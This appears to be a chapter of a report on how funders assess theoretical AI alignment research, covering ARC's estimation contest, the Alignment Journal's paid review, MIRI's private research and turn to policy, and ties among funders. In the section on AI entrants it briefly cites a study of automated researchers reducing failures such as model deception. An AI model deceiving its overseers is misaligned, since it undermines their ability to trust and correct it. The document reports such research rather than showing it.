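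The organisers had partly foreseen this. Besides ARC's judged awards, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* offered community prizes of $500 to $5,000, and AIcrowd considers public write-ups for them. These incentives seem to have worked for some teams. After one team published its method for skipping unnecessary calculations, another combined it with the evenly spread inputs and got the lowest published error so far. But when AIcrowd re-scored the public leaderboard, two entries with errors far below anything in the published work disappeared from the top. According to jamesrahenry, they were removed and not explained, so other contestants learned nothing from them.

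### What a score leaves out

Contestants also spent a lot of effort on the score itself. AIcrowd counts each program's arithmetic with a special software library, and some contestants closely studied how much the library counted for each operation. One improved his score by 7.5% by rearranging his program's calculations without changing its accuracy. ARC had warned at the start that people could cheat the counter, for example by altering the totals it kept in memory. In Phase 2 AIcrowd banned all calculation outside the library. It also planned to fix some of the flaws contestants had reported and re-score the affected entries.

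The more serious omission is trained networks, which several people asked for and which ARC ultimately cares about. ARC replied that contestants who knew how the networks had been trained could use a lot of computing power beforehand to fit a program that predicts the answers, and mechanistic methods would struggle to compete with it. It also argued that the messiness of random networks persists in trained ones, so researchers need to handle it first. If no good method exists even for random networks, ARC wants to find out soon and give up on the project.

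This is a good defence of the task as a first step, and unusually direct about what failure would mean, but the score doesn't measure safety. A program's rank shows a funder that its estimates are accurate, and the number of teams it beat roughly indicates how hard that was. Whether accurate estimates for random networks will help with trained ones depends entirely on ARC's choice of task, and no contestant can win by showing that ARC chose badly. In the ELK contest, by contrast, ARC could pay someone for clarifying the problem.

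### Entrants that are AI systems

ARC encouraged contestants to use AI systems. It held the contest partly to see whether such systems could make progress on its problems by improving a well-defined number, though it wasn't sure it could draw general insights from programs that AI had mostly written.

Recent results suggest that AI systems can often make progress on well-defined alignment problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours on the same benchmarks, and the best automated methods outperformed the researchers' methods. Eight hours is short for a research problem, but many contest entrants can't spare much more.

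ARC has already had help from an AI system without offering a prize. It had conjectured a stronger form of its matching sampling principle, in which some mechanistic method always beats sampling by a small margin. For sampling, adding up the expected errors V/N for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that the total for some mechanistic method would always be finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) describes several kinds of problem where this is true, and a counterexample showing that it isn't true in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof in a collaboration between the two organisations. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only claims to match sampling.

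A mathematical conjecture suits a prize contest because anyone with the skill can check a disproof. The ELK contest had no such check, so someone at ARC had to read all 197 proposals and decide whether each one held up.

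## Forum discussion and the Alignment journal

ARC had to read every entry to its ELK contest, but most theoretical alignment research has no guaranteed readers. Researchers post it on the Alignment Forum or the larger discussion site LessWrong and hope that someone qualified will reply. In 2026 a group of researchers started a specialist journal, partly because they thought these posts seldom receive a serious review.

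### A forum instead of a journal

The Alignment Forum opened fully in 2018 and replaced a smaller site for agent foundations. In *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)*, Habryka, Pace and colleagues wrote that they wanted a single online hub where alignment researchers could discuss every idea in the field. Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry about the forum, quotes the founders, who said they might have started a journal two decades earlier but thought a forum could now provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

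Only approved members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, though moderators can promote good LessWrong posts to it. Members' forum posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment, so outsiders can still object to them.

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and popular ones stay visible for longer. Votes from users whose earlier writing was popular count for more. On LessWrong, a "strong" vote from a long-established user can count about ten times as much as an ordinary vote from a newcomer, so one veteran who likes a post can outvote nine newcomers who spot a mistake in it. The weighting protects the site from crowds of new accounts, but a user can earn a heavier vote with essays on any subject, so it is weak evidence that she can check a proof. Voters also don't have to check anything before voting. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the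 opening of *The Alignment Journal* in a post that had 89 points before it had any comments.

Every December, LessWrong's users nominate posts from the previous year that they still find valuable, review them, and vote on a ranking. By then readers have some idea whether anyone has used a post's ideas, which a conference referee can't know. This makes the annual review better suited to judging relevance than correctness. Nobody assigns reviewers, and forgotten posts don't get reviewed, so a mistake in an obscure proof will probably survive.

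In 2021 the forum members Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to review posts as referees would. They asked for suggestions and published a few long reviews, including one of a thought experiment about what AI developers could build with a trillion times more computing power. They also wanted to learn whether any alignment researcher can give useful feedback on any other's work. The project did not become a regular service. Careful refereeing can take days, and a forum gives volunteers little reason to keep doing it.

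### What comments catch and miss

Forums are good at improving ideas that are not yet developed enough to be papers. For example, a comment by Scott Viteri helped David Dalrymple win his ELK prize, and a conference would not have published either the comment or the idea. Forum readers can also question the purpose of a project. Commenting on the results of the AI Alignment Awards, Ryan Carey questioned whether the shutdown contest had posed the right problem. A referee judging a single entry would have had little reason to raise that question.

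Comments are less reliable for settling technical claims. No editor could make the commenter with the private code for ARC's 432-parameter network show it or withdraw his claim. Authors also don't have to answer their critics, although other readers can see when they haven't.

A proof posted online may go unchecked. MIRI's paper on unbounded delays was already available as a preprint when Open Philanthropy's reviewer found the problems in its main proof. This is only one case, but it suggests that assigning someone to read a paper can matter more than making it public.

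Nobody seems to have measured how many of the proofs on the forum get a careful check. The founders of the Alignment Journal say that informal feedback is extremely uneven, and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. They have an interest in saying so, but the complaint is plausible. Nearly everyone on the site is interested in when advanced AI will arrive, but a post on logical uncertainty may have only five readers who could find its errors, and they may be busy. The founders also used LessWrong to ask for criticism of their own plans, and forums work well for that kind of request.

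### What the journal will accept

The Alignment Journal publishes work on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. A paper must make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" would qualify, as would a theorem. Editors will normally reject new benchmarks, evaluations with no conceptual advance, and interpretability results that only report what someone found inside a model.

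The journal also invites negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Stuart Armstrong's failed proposal for utility indifference would qualify, and ARC's 2021 report on ELK might too. Few conferences would have a suitable category for either.

Accepted papers must be correct, insightful and valuable. A correct paper gives readers good grounds to believe its claims and displays serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary. An insightful paper advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A valuable paper should be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". The journal doesn't always require novelty, so it can accept a good synthesis of existing work. Under these rules, MIRI could have submitted a paper about the conflict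 between its two preprints on logical uncertainty.

### Paying people to read

The journal's plan is to buy the attention that a forum leaves to chance. In its early plans, the Alignment Journal expected to pay reviewers about $500 to $2,000 each and to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper. It set out one possible schedule:

| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base | $100, plus $20 per page without appendices |
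| "Excellent" review | Doubles the base |
| Early review | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $300 |

An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered after three weeks, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered after two weeks by a reviewer who also wrote the abstract, would earn $1,500.

The schedule works poorly for mathematical papers, because authors often put their proofs in appendices. The base pay for a paper with 10 pages of text and 40 pages of proofs is $300. A reviewer who skims the proofs and sends in an ordinary report after one week earns $600, the same as one who spends all four weeks on the proofs and writes an excellent report. The founders call the schedule an experiment, expect to adjust it, and mention setting an "effective page length" for papers with long appendices. They would need to make some adjustment if they want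 reviewers to check proofs.

The founders acknowledge other problems with payment. Editors might favour their friends when they decide which reviews were excellent, and some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money. The founders plan to let reviewers send it to a charity instead, though they concede that this is a much weaker incentive.

Editors will find reviewers through authors' suggestions, software, and public listings where researchers can volunteer to review a particular paper. Volunteers are likely to be interested in the work, but they may also be more sympathetic to its assumptions than a stranger would be. Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss the paper with its authors, and the journal plans to publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. The founders admit that this would not hold reviewers accountable for unfairly getting a good paper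 rejected.

### Abstracts written by reviewers

For each paper the Alignment Journal publishes, a reviewer will write a second abstract, now called a review summary, to help people decide whether to read the paper. The journal's founders tried this in 2025 on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a conference on the mathematics of alignment. Reviewers could earn up to $500, and each paper cost about $850 in fees. The journal reprints three of the resulting abstracts.

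One review concerns a paper on when random neural networks behave like random functions, a question connected to one of ARC's conjectures. The anonymous reviewer calls the main theorem a "fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful. Another review, by Daniel Alexander Herrmann, covers a paper by Demski on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Demski gives conditions under which an agent that follows a certain theory would never want to rewrite itself to follow a different one. Herrmann warns that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He sees the paper's value in its definition of a fair decision problem.

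A funder would learn more from these few paragraphs than from an acceptance at NeurIPS. Herrmann separates how hard the proofs were from how useful the concepts are, which the 2016 reviewers of MIRI's work often struggled to do. But he recommends the paper to people interested in decision theory and doesn't discuss whether it would make an AI system safer. The anonymous reviewer reports the authors' argument that their conjecture would give interpretability research a concrete goal, but doesn't say whether the argument is good.

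The procedure may also soften the abstracts. If authors can't persuade the reviewer or editor to change an abstract, they may withdraw the paper, and then the journal publishes nothing. The founders saw very little conflict over the ODYSSEY abstracts and expect withdrawals to be rare. Still, editors will look for wording that both sides can accept, and the ODYSSEY reviewers had instructions to describe specific deficiencies and avoid an overall verdict.

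The journal plans to list papers publicly once they pass an editor's first check, but rejected papers won't get a public abstract. Outsiders will be able to notice when a listed paper is never published, though they won't know whether the reviewers found an error or the authors changed their minds. This is still more than a forum provides, where a bad post just gets a low score or no attention.

### What AI tools can check

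The Alignment Journal intends to let authors and reviewers use AI systems freely. It is developing a tool to help editors find quickly confirmed mistakes before they send a paper to reviewers. If the tool proves accurate, software might later return flagged papers to their authors before any editor sees them. The journal also expects to give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, at about $30 per paper, but only after they submit their own, so that the AI's opinion doesn't influence theirs.

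The best evidence for such tools comes from conferences. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, for under $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with especially large gaps in finding technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI caught problems humans would struggle to catch, and 49% said it missed problems humans would catch. Only 14% said the AI review changed their evaluation. The survey recorded opinions about the reviews and did not count the real errors they found.

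The AI reviewers were weak at judging novelty and significance. If that holds for alignment papers, AI tools will mostly help with correctness, which was the easiest of the three to get an outside reviewer to judge. They could still help a small field a lot by freeing its few experts from checking algebra. The founders also think language models can suggest reviewers from neighbouring subjects whom editors wouldn't know, and an editor can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion.

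### Who runs it, and what it has published

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are the managing editors, but eight senior editors decide on papers. At least four of the eight hold university posts, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Benjamin Van Roy at Stanford, who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. Another senior editor, Vanessa Kosoy, is a former MIRI research associate who now leads her own theoretical agenda. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, give strategic advice and don't normally handle papers. An adviser can also agree to hear complaints against the editors.

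The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added support, and the company NTT Research contributed in kind. The journal legally belongs to Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs a fellowship in the field, but the journal is expected to become independent.

The journal began by inviting selected authors and opened to general submissions on 22 October 2026. It had published nothing by then. Its homepage listed four papers under review, two of which had no reviewers yet, and three of the nine reviewer places were filled. The list was too new to show whether the payments attract reviewers, but finding willing experts is the part of the plan most likely to go wrong.

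### Correctness, difficulty and relevance

A forum can show that a result is wrong as soon as one reader posts a convincing counterexample, but a lack of objections doesn't show that the result is right, since it may mean only that nobody checked. A journal provides better evidence of correctness if its reviewers actually read the proofs, though peer review elsewhere is noisy and a few paid reviewers can miss errors too.

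Neither forum discussion nor the journal directly assesses how hard a result was to get. Difficulty isn't one of the journal's criteria, and an expert will mention it in a reviewer abstract only if she thinks readers need to know. That is reasonable for a journal, since an easy proof can be important. But a funder that wants to know whether a group is unusually able still has to ask someone, as Open Philanthropy did.

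A forum has an advantage in judging relevance. Its readers constantly argue about whether a whole line of research could make AI safe, and they can return to the question years later. The journal's criterion is instead whether a paper is valuable to "at least some alignment researchers". Five people working on the same agenda could sincerely find one another's papers the most valuable thing to read, even if the agenda has no bearing on real AI systems. The journal's founders don't claim they can judge a paper's long-term effect on the world. For a funder, acceptance is therefore evidence only that the work is sound and interesting to specialists.

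### Does a specialist journal reduce isolation?

The founders want to bring academics, company researchers and independent researchers together, and paying reviewers should help. A journal that keeps looking for qualified outsiders and pays them could build a pool of people who know the field's questions but don't depend on the field for a career.

It could also have the opposite effect. The journal is archival, so authors can't publish the same work elsewhere, although they must post a public preprint. MIRI's paper on the grain of truth problem appeared at UAI, where AI researchers with no interest in MIRI might come across it. If the best papers of this kind now go to a journal that mainly alignment researchers read, they will be better refereed, but fewer people outside the field will come across them. The journal will consider substantial extensions of conference papers, so authors can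 reach both audiences, but only by writing two papers.

Which effect is stronger will depend mostly on whom the editors recruit. The journal has promised to publish aggregate data about its process, and the most useful figure would be the share of reviewers who had never worked on alignment.

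## Drift: MIRI's closed research and its change of aims

From 2018 MIRI kept most of its new results private, so referees could not judge them. By 2024 it had given up the project its leaders were most excited about, parted with its agent foundations team, and made policy and public communication its main work.

MIRI announced these changes itself, but a group can announce drift as easily as a sensible change of plan. To tell them apart, an outsider also needs to know what prompted each change and whether anyone outside the group could check it. It helps if the group had stated a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for ending a line of work.

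When MIRI (2024) explained its turn to policy, it gave its own history of its aims:

| Period | Main focus |
|---|---|
| From 2000 | Reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible |
| From about 2003 | The problem of aligning such an AI |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with humanity's survival and with clear thinking |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations, and a good start for the new alignment field |
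| 2017–2020 | New research directions with a lot of engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Searching for more promising plans |
| From 2023 | Policy and communication |

The first change is the easiest to justify. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral, so they wanted one soon. Yudkowsky then examined that assumption and decided he had been completely wrong. Anyone can follow the argument against it without private evidence. The later changes depend on research results and forecasts, which are much harder to check.

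### The machine learning agenda and a target for 2020

By 2016 MIRI had a second technical agenda, on AI systems built with machine learning. In a discussion of its fundraiser that year, MIRI said this agenda assumed a rather pessimistic future, in which developers would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, using methods hardly better understood than deep learning was then. Open Philanthropy's advisors had the same future in mind when they doubted that agent foundations would be useful in time.

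According to MIRI (2016), the first Open Philanthropy grant was meant to support both the agent foundations and machine learning agendas, and impressive machine learning results were one possible reason to renew it. But MIRI's 2024 history goes straight from agent foundations to the directions of 2017. MIRI may have explained elsewhere what happened to the machine learning agenda, but a donor who relied on the history wouldn't know the agenda had existed.

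In 2015 Soares had also set a target of developing a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and acts on the world from outside it. A naturalised version would describe an agent that has limited resources and is part of the world it reasons about. Soares called the target very ambitious, and in 2016 he thought logical induction was a promising step towards it.

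This was close to a stopping rule, since it named a result and a year, and outsiders could have judged a published theory. But Soares didn't say what MIRI would do if it missed the target, and MIRI didn't return to that target in its strategy update at the end of 2020.

In the same 2016 discussion, MIRI's Rob Bensinger argued against putting more weight on publication. He wrote that nonprofits had the advantage of being able to do work that suited neither industry's need for profit nor academia's pressure to publish, and that if MIRI recreated that pressure, it would be better off at a university. Gregory Lewis, the critic who had bet against MIRI's next review, replied that MIRI also had little of the other usual evidence of good research, such as endorsement by academics and collaboration with industry.

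### Private by default

In 2017 MIRI began several new projects because of recent changes in its "overall picture of the strategic landscape" (MIRI, 2017). A year later, Nate Soares outlined the projects in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). MIRI wanted a new foundation for optimisation to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. It was also looking for parts of thinking that a machine could do transparently, and running experiments on specific alignment problems. Soares called the goal "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense.

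Soares also announced that most results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit for safety. One reason was that a good theory of how to aim an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of a discovery that is safe to share. It calculates upper and lower bounds instead of a single number, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but never faster. His other example was probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

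He was also worried about the researchers' own thinking, because people at MIRI flinched from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. That is some evidence that secrecy produces more ideas, but it doesn't show that the ideas were better. Finally, he thought outsiders would get little from half-formed thoughts. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, and most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell expressed the ideas in three lines.

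Soares acknowledged that closed research would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and to get useful feedback from outside scientists, and harder for donors to know whether the work deserved support. He said MIRI could now accept these drawbacks partly because it was less short of money than before. Donors' support had therefore made it easier for MIRI to do without their scrutiny.

MIRI staff judged the work mainly by abstract arguments, which Soares said had only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding could do. He wrote that many of them had long-term models of which early achievements would indicate progress, but he didn't list those achievements. He was encouraged that the work kept raising exciting new questions, and nobody at MIRI expected it to "die soon". These are reasonable grounds for a researcher's enthusiasm, but a project that is making no progress can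 also raise exciting questions for years.

He made one claim that a mathematician could have checked. He said he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is about how an agent can trust a successor much like itself. He promised a paper soon, or "at least, eventually."

When Soares described the new directions, he did not name any result that MIRI had to reach by a certain date, or any outsider who would look at the work in confidence, as Dewey and Christiano had done with logical induction in 2016.

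### From "a great year" to "largely failed"

MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), published in May, called 2018 "a great year" and said that the organisation's research had "continued apace". In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy between those last two statements.

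MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said MIRI was scaling back the work because it had made less concrete progress than expected. No single result had refuted the approach. Soares wasn't sure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, and some colleagues still had hope for the theory. He stopped mainly because he thought the work was too slow for a field with a deadline.

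This argument can be sound, but checking it requires estimates of how much work is left, how fast it is going, and how soon AGI will arrive. Suppose a project needs ten equal steps and has finished one in three years. At that pace it needs another 27 years, so a leader who expects AGI in 15 years should try something else, while one who expects it in 40 can carry on. MIRI's 2020 statement gave none of these estimates. MIRI later published one, from a poll in the autumn of 2023 that most of its researchers answered. Their median forecast for AGI was 9 years away, and the mean was 14.6.

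The way MIRI reached its decision suggests that its earlier feedback had been slow. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to shared houses in the countryside. MIRI found that they got feedback faster there and spent more effort on experiments that could settle a disagreement, so they changed direction more often. It called the shift away from the 2017 projects the biggest of these changes.

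MIRI then behaved as one would hope after a failure. It told donors about it, let some staff leave for work that suited them better, and allowed others to try to rescue the research. It also held no formal winter fundraiser, preferring to make its case once its plans were firmer. But it didn't publish the failed ideas, and it warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so readers couldn't infer much about the private work.

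Later statements are no more informative. In a comment on the fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee giving a personal opinion wrote that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The dates only partly overlap with those of the 2017 projects, so an outsider can't tell whether this was the same failure or another one.

### Policy and communication first

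By early 2024 MIRI had decided that policy and communication would probably come before research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and events in 2023 had made it more hopeful about governments. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and policymakers and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was TIME's most-read page for a week, and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum where the chair opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

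MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the new aim as an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time, until the world found a realistic way forward.

MIRI had argued almost the opposite in 2018. Soares wrote that most people motivated by AGI safety were already doing outreach of some kind and that MIRI's comparative advantage was research. He also thought scientists would listen to warnings about AI only once the people giving them had become less confused. In 2024 MIRI thought the audience had changed, though it didn't claim to have resolved the confusion. Outsiders could check much of the change in audience from public events, but they could check MIRI's judgement that technical research was hopelessly slow only by comparing it with other researchers' opinions.

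Some people at MIRI disagreed, including one whose objection appears in a footnote to the announcement. This person thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted MIRI to do more technical work that regulators and AI companies could use. Publishing the objection let donors see that the decision was contested.

MIRI again set no stopping rule, and its pessimism would make one hard to write. It thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to save the world but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew. If governments signed nothing for ten years, MIRI would have expected that, so donors would learn very little about whether their money was well spent. They would learn more from intermediate targets, such as a given number of governments building the capacity to shut down a dangerous project.

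### The end of the agent foundations team

The agent foundations team continued after the failure of 2020 but left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, and that rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding, before deciding to part.

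In the comments, one reader asked for a post-mortem on MIRI's agent foundations work. Another asked why an organisation that wanted a long pause in AI would stop supporting the research that people would need to do during the pause. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations work existed, but that its leaders didn't have "enough aggregate hope" in it to keep supporting it. The reply gives the leaders' opinion as the reason, but not the evidence behind that opinion.

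Abram Demski, who had lost his job at MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that working there had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive research. He said there had always been the idea that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, but he had never been clear what. If the staff didn't know how a success would be used, they would have had trouble judging which results were progress toward it.

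Demski also thought that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. He noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. Soares had predicted in 2018 that privacy would produce a significant net speed-up. Neither measured the effect, and they may have had different projects in mind, since Demski is known mainly for theoretical work that MIRI often published. Demski was also giving only his own view, soon after he lost his job. But the shorter feedback cycles that MIRI welcomed in 2020 fit his account better than Soares's prediction. Demski still thought researchers should keep some work secret, mainly dangerous work on AI capabilities.

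The research continued at Resolution, an organisation that wants to automate alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who wrote the main preprints of the 2016 review, joined him, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni there. He says the group is keeping to the spirit of the MIRI team, and that its first projects concern concepts, trust between agents, and the foundations of game theory. Gillen agrees with MIRI that such work probably won't help much if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers slowing the race to build it generally a higher priority, but he thinks somebody should keep adding to the knowledge that alignment would need.

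Gillen worried that automating alignment research might also make AI systems more capable. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, and he wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed everything it did. Because he stated the worry at the start, outsiders can compare Resolution's later work with it.

### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. Its communications team had roughly seven full-time staff, counting Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller. A separate governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI still supported a little technical alignment research in-house.

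Outsiders can check this work much more easily than the research of 2018. Any lawyer can look for loopholes in a draft agreement, and anyone can count a book's sales. It is harder to tell whether the book makes governments act, and MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. For 2026, it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and forms of communication worked.

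### Drift or an admitted failure?

One could read this history as drift hidden by secrecy. MIRI set a target for 2020 and didn't report on it, left its machine learning agenda out of its own history, and called 2018 a great year for research, though that research failed soon afterwards. Outsiders also learned almost nothing from the failure, because they don't know what MIRI tried. If the theory was wrong, somebody else may spend years on the same mistake.

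But MIRI announced the failure in 2020 and moved its leaders to other work, though it could easily have said less. It had just received its largest grant, its research was private, and no outside reviewer was about to expose the failure. It also gave reasons for leaving the 2017 directions and for turning to policy, so neither change is drift in the sense used here. It is less clear whether starting the 2017 projects was drift, because "strategic landscape" could cover almost any reason, though MIRI pointed readers to longer explanations. The machine learning agenda is the most likely case of drift.

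Accountability is a separate matter, because MIRI admitted that its research had failed only after it had decided to stop. Donors who funded that research in 2018 and 2019 had no independent evidence with which to reach the same conclusion earlier or dispute it later. The admission is good evidence that MIRI's leaders are honest about failure, but much weaker evidence that they recognised it promptly.

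MIRI could have set a stopping rule without revealing any secrets. In 2018 it could have written down what it expected to achieve by the end of 2020 and given the list to one trusted outsider, who could later have told donors whether MIRI had missed its targets narrowly or by a long way. Either answer would have helped settle whether the work was too slow or the theory was wrong.

### Drift towards what funders can judge

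Openness can cause drift too, if researchers move towards whatever donors find easiest to assess. Money was probably not the main reason for MIRI's turn to policy, though. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) thought the new strategy might be easier to fund than its alignment research, because the argument for it was much simpler and less technical. But it also warned that raising money might become harder. It had about $16 million in reserve, enough for two years, and hadn't run a formal fundraiser since 2019.

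Soares gave better evidence in a footnote to his 2018 post. He apologised that all the MIRI papers he had written for academic publication did a "pretty bad job" of saying what he had been confused about before. He knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose message was that its authors had become a little less confused, and such a message tends to sound obvious once stated. So even at a group with little need to publish, writing for referees had kept the main point out of the papers. In another footnote he claimed that many researchers elsewhere chose technical problems partly to strengthen the field and attract others to it, though he didn't name any.

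*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reports a similar bias in its own coverage. It tries to include early work that is hard to explain, but says it mostly fails and captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody could already write a paper. A funder who uses the survey to find projects will therefore mostly see the easily explained ones, though this doesn't show that researchers are changing their subjects.

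A whole field can drift this way even if no researcher does. Suppose a field's projects are equally good, but half are easy to assess and half are hard. If funders renew 80% of the easy ones each year and 50% of the hard ones, then after four rounds about 87% of the surviving projects will be easy to assess. With renewal rates of 80% and 70%, the share is still 63%. Funders could cause this simply by preferring clear evidence. Nobody seems to have measured the real renewal rates for the two kinds of project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure works against this bias, because one enthusiastic recommender is enough for a grant.

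MIRI tries to resist the pressure openly. When a donor in the 2025 discussion asked for a list of its outputs and spending over several years, an employee replied that MIRI wanted to stay free to try odd things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. The employee said that people who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less. When the donor then asked which projects had been big successes and how MIRI could tell, the employee named the agent foundations team, which MIRI had parted with the year before, and the book. The employee also said that MIRI's estimates of its own chances were "pretty calibrated", but gave no list of past estimates and results that a donor could use to check this.

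## When funders, reviewers and researchers know one another

Donors who can't check a research group's record usually ask somebody who knows the field. In long-term AI safety research, that person may well be a friend, former colleague or funder of the researchers, which is why critics call the field insular. Such ties can weaken a person's judgement even when everybody involved is honest.

### What a second opinion is worth

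Suppose half of the projects that reach a funder are good, and each judge approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A project approved by one judge has a 70% chance of being good. If three judges approve it independently, the chance is 93%. But if the three discuss it over dinner and adopt the opinion of whoever speaks first, their approvals count as one, and the chance is still 70%. If they do this for half of the projects and judge the rest independently, the chance is only 76%.

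A technical advisor, a grant officer and the readers of a forum may all approve of a small theory group. If they read the same essays and trust the same few people, a donor should count their approval as little more than one opinion.

Criticism from a friend is also better evidence than praise from one. Suppose a judge who likes a researcher approves 90% of her good projects and 60% of her bad ones. He is only 1.5 times as likely to approve a good project as a bad one, but four times as likely to reject a bad one as a good one (40% against 10%).

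Selection can have a similar effect even when the people involved aren't friends. People who work on an agenda tend to be those who find the arguments for it convincing. This hardly affects judgements of correctness, because a mathematician who rejects the agenda can still check a proof. It affects judgements of relevance much more, since the people who know an agenda best mostly accept its premises already.

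### Ties on the public record

MIRI and Open Philanthropy had ties beyond Paul Christiano, an advisor in the 2016 review who had worked with MIRI. Open Philanthropy wrote that years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to make AI risk a focus area. So MIRI had helped persuade its funder that the problem was important before the funder judged MIRI's work on it. Two other Open Philanthropy grantees had received substantial early support from MIRI. Open Philanthropy also counted MIRI's closeness to its own values, especially effective altruism, in MIRI's favour.

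Even so, its advisors mostly doubted that agent foundations would help. They had reasons to be sympathetic, so their doubts are good evidence against simple favouritism.

The following spring, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. This was 60 times its first grant to MIRI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of its public explanation that two of its technical advisors, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

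Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best met its criteria, based "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisors were OpenAI employees, so an outsider in 2017 had good reason to discount their opinion. However, Open Philanthropy also spoke to other AI labs and safety organisations, and the advisors were right that OpenAI would become important.

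Open Philanthropy planned a more thorough review after three years, partly to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. Because Karnofsky led the funder and held the OpenAI board seat, any such review would have partly covered his own work.

Karnofsky later sat on ARC's board, so ARC gave him no prize in its ELK contest, though his would have been the second-largest of the first round. ARC handled the conflict well by disclosing both the tie and the prize he missed. The rule kept ARC from awarding money to its own director, but the judges still had to assess his ideas.

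Later moves have made the network denser. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces some of them. METR, which tests AI models, began as a project of ARC. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former Coefficient Giving staff. Christiano went from OpenAI to ARC, then to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and returned to ARC in 2026. According to the article, he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, now the president of Anthropic, and has publicly disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

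None of this shows that anyone made a dishonest decision, and the people Transformer interviewed generally thought those involved acted in good faith. The article acknowledges that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so even this criticism came from inside the network.
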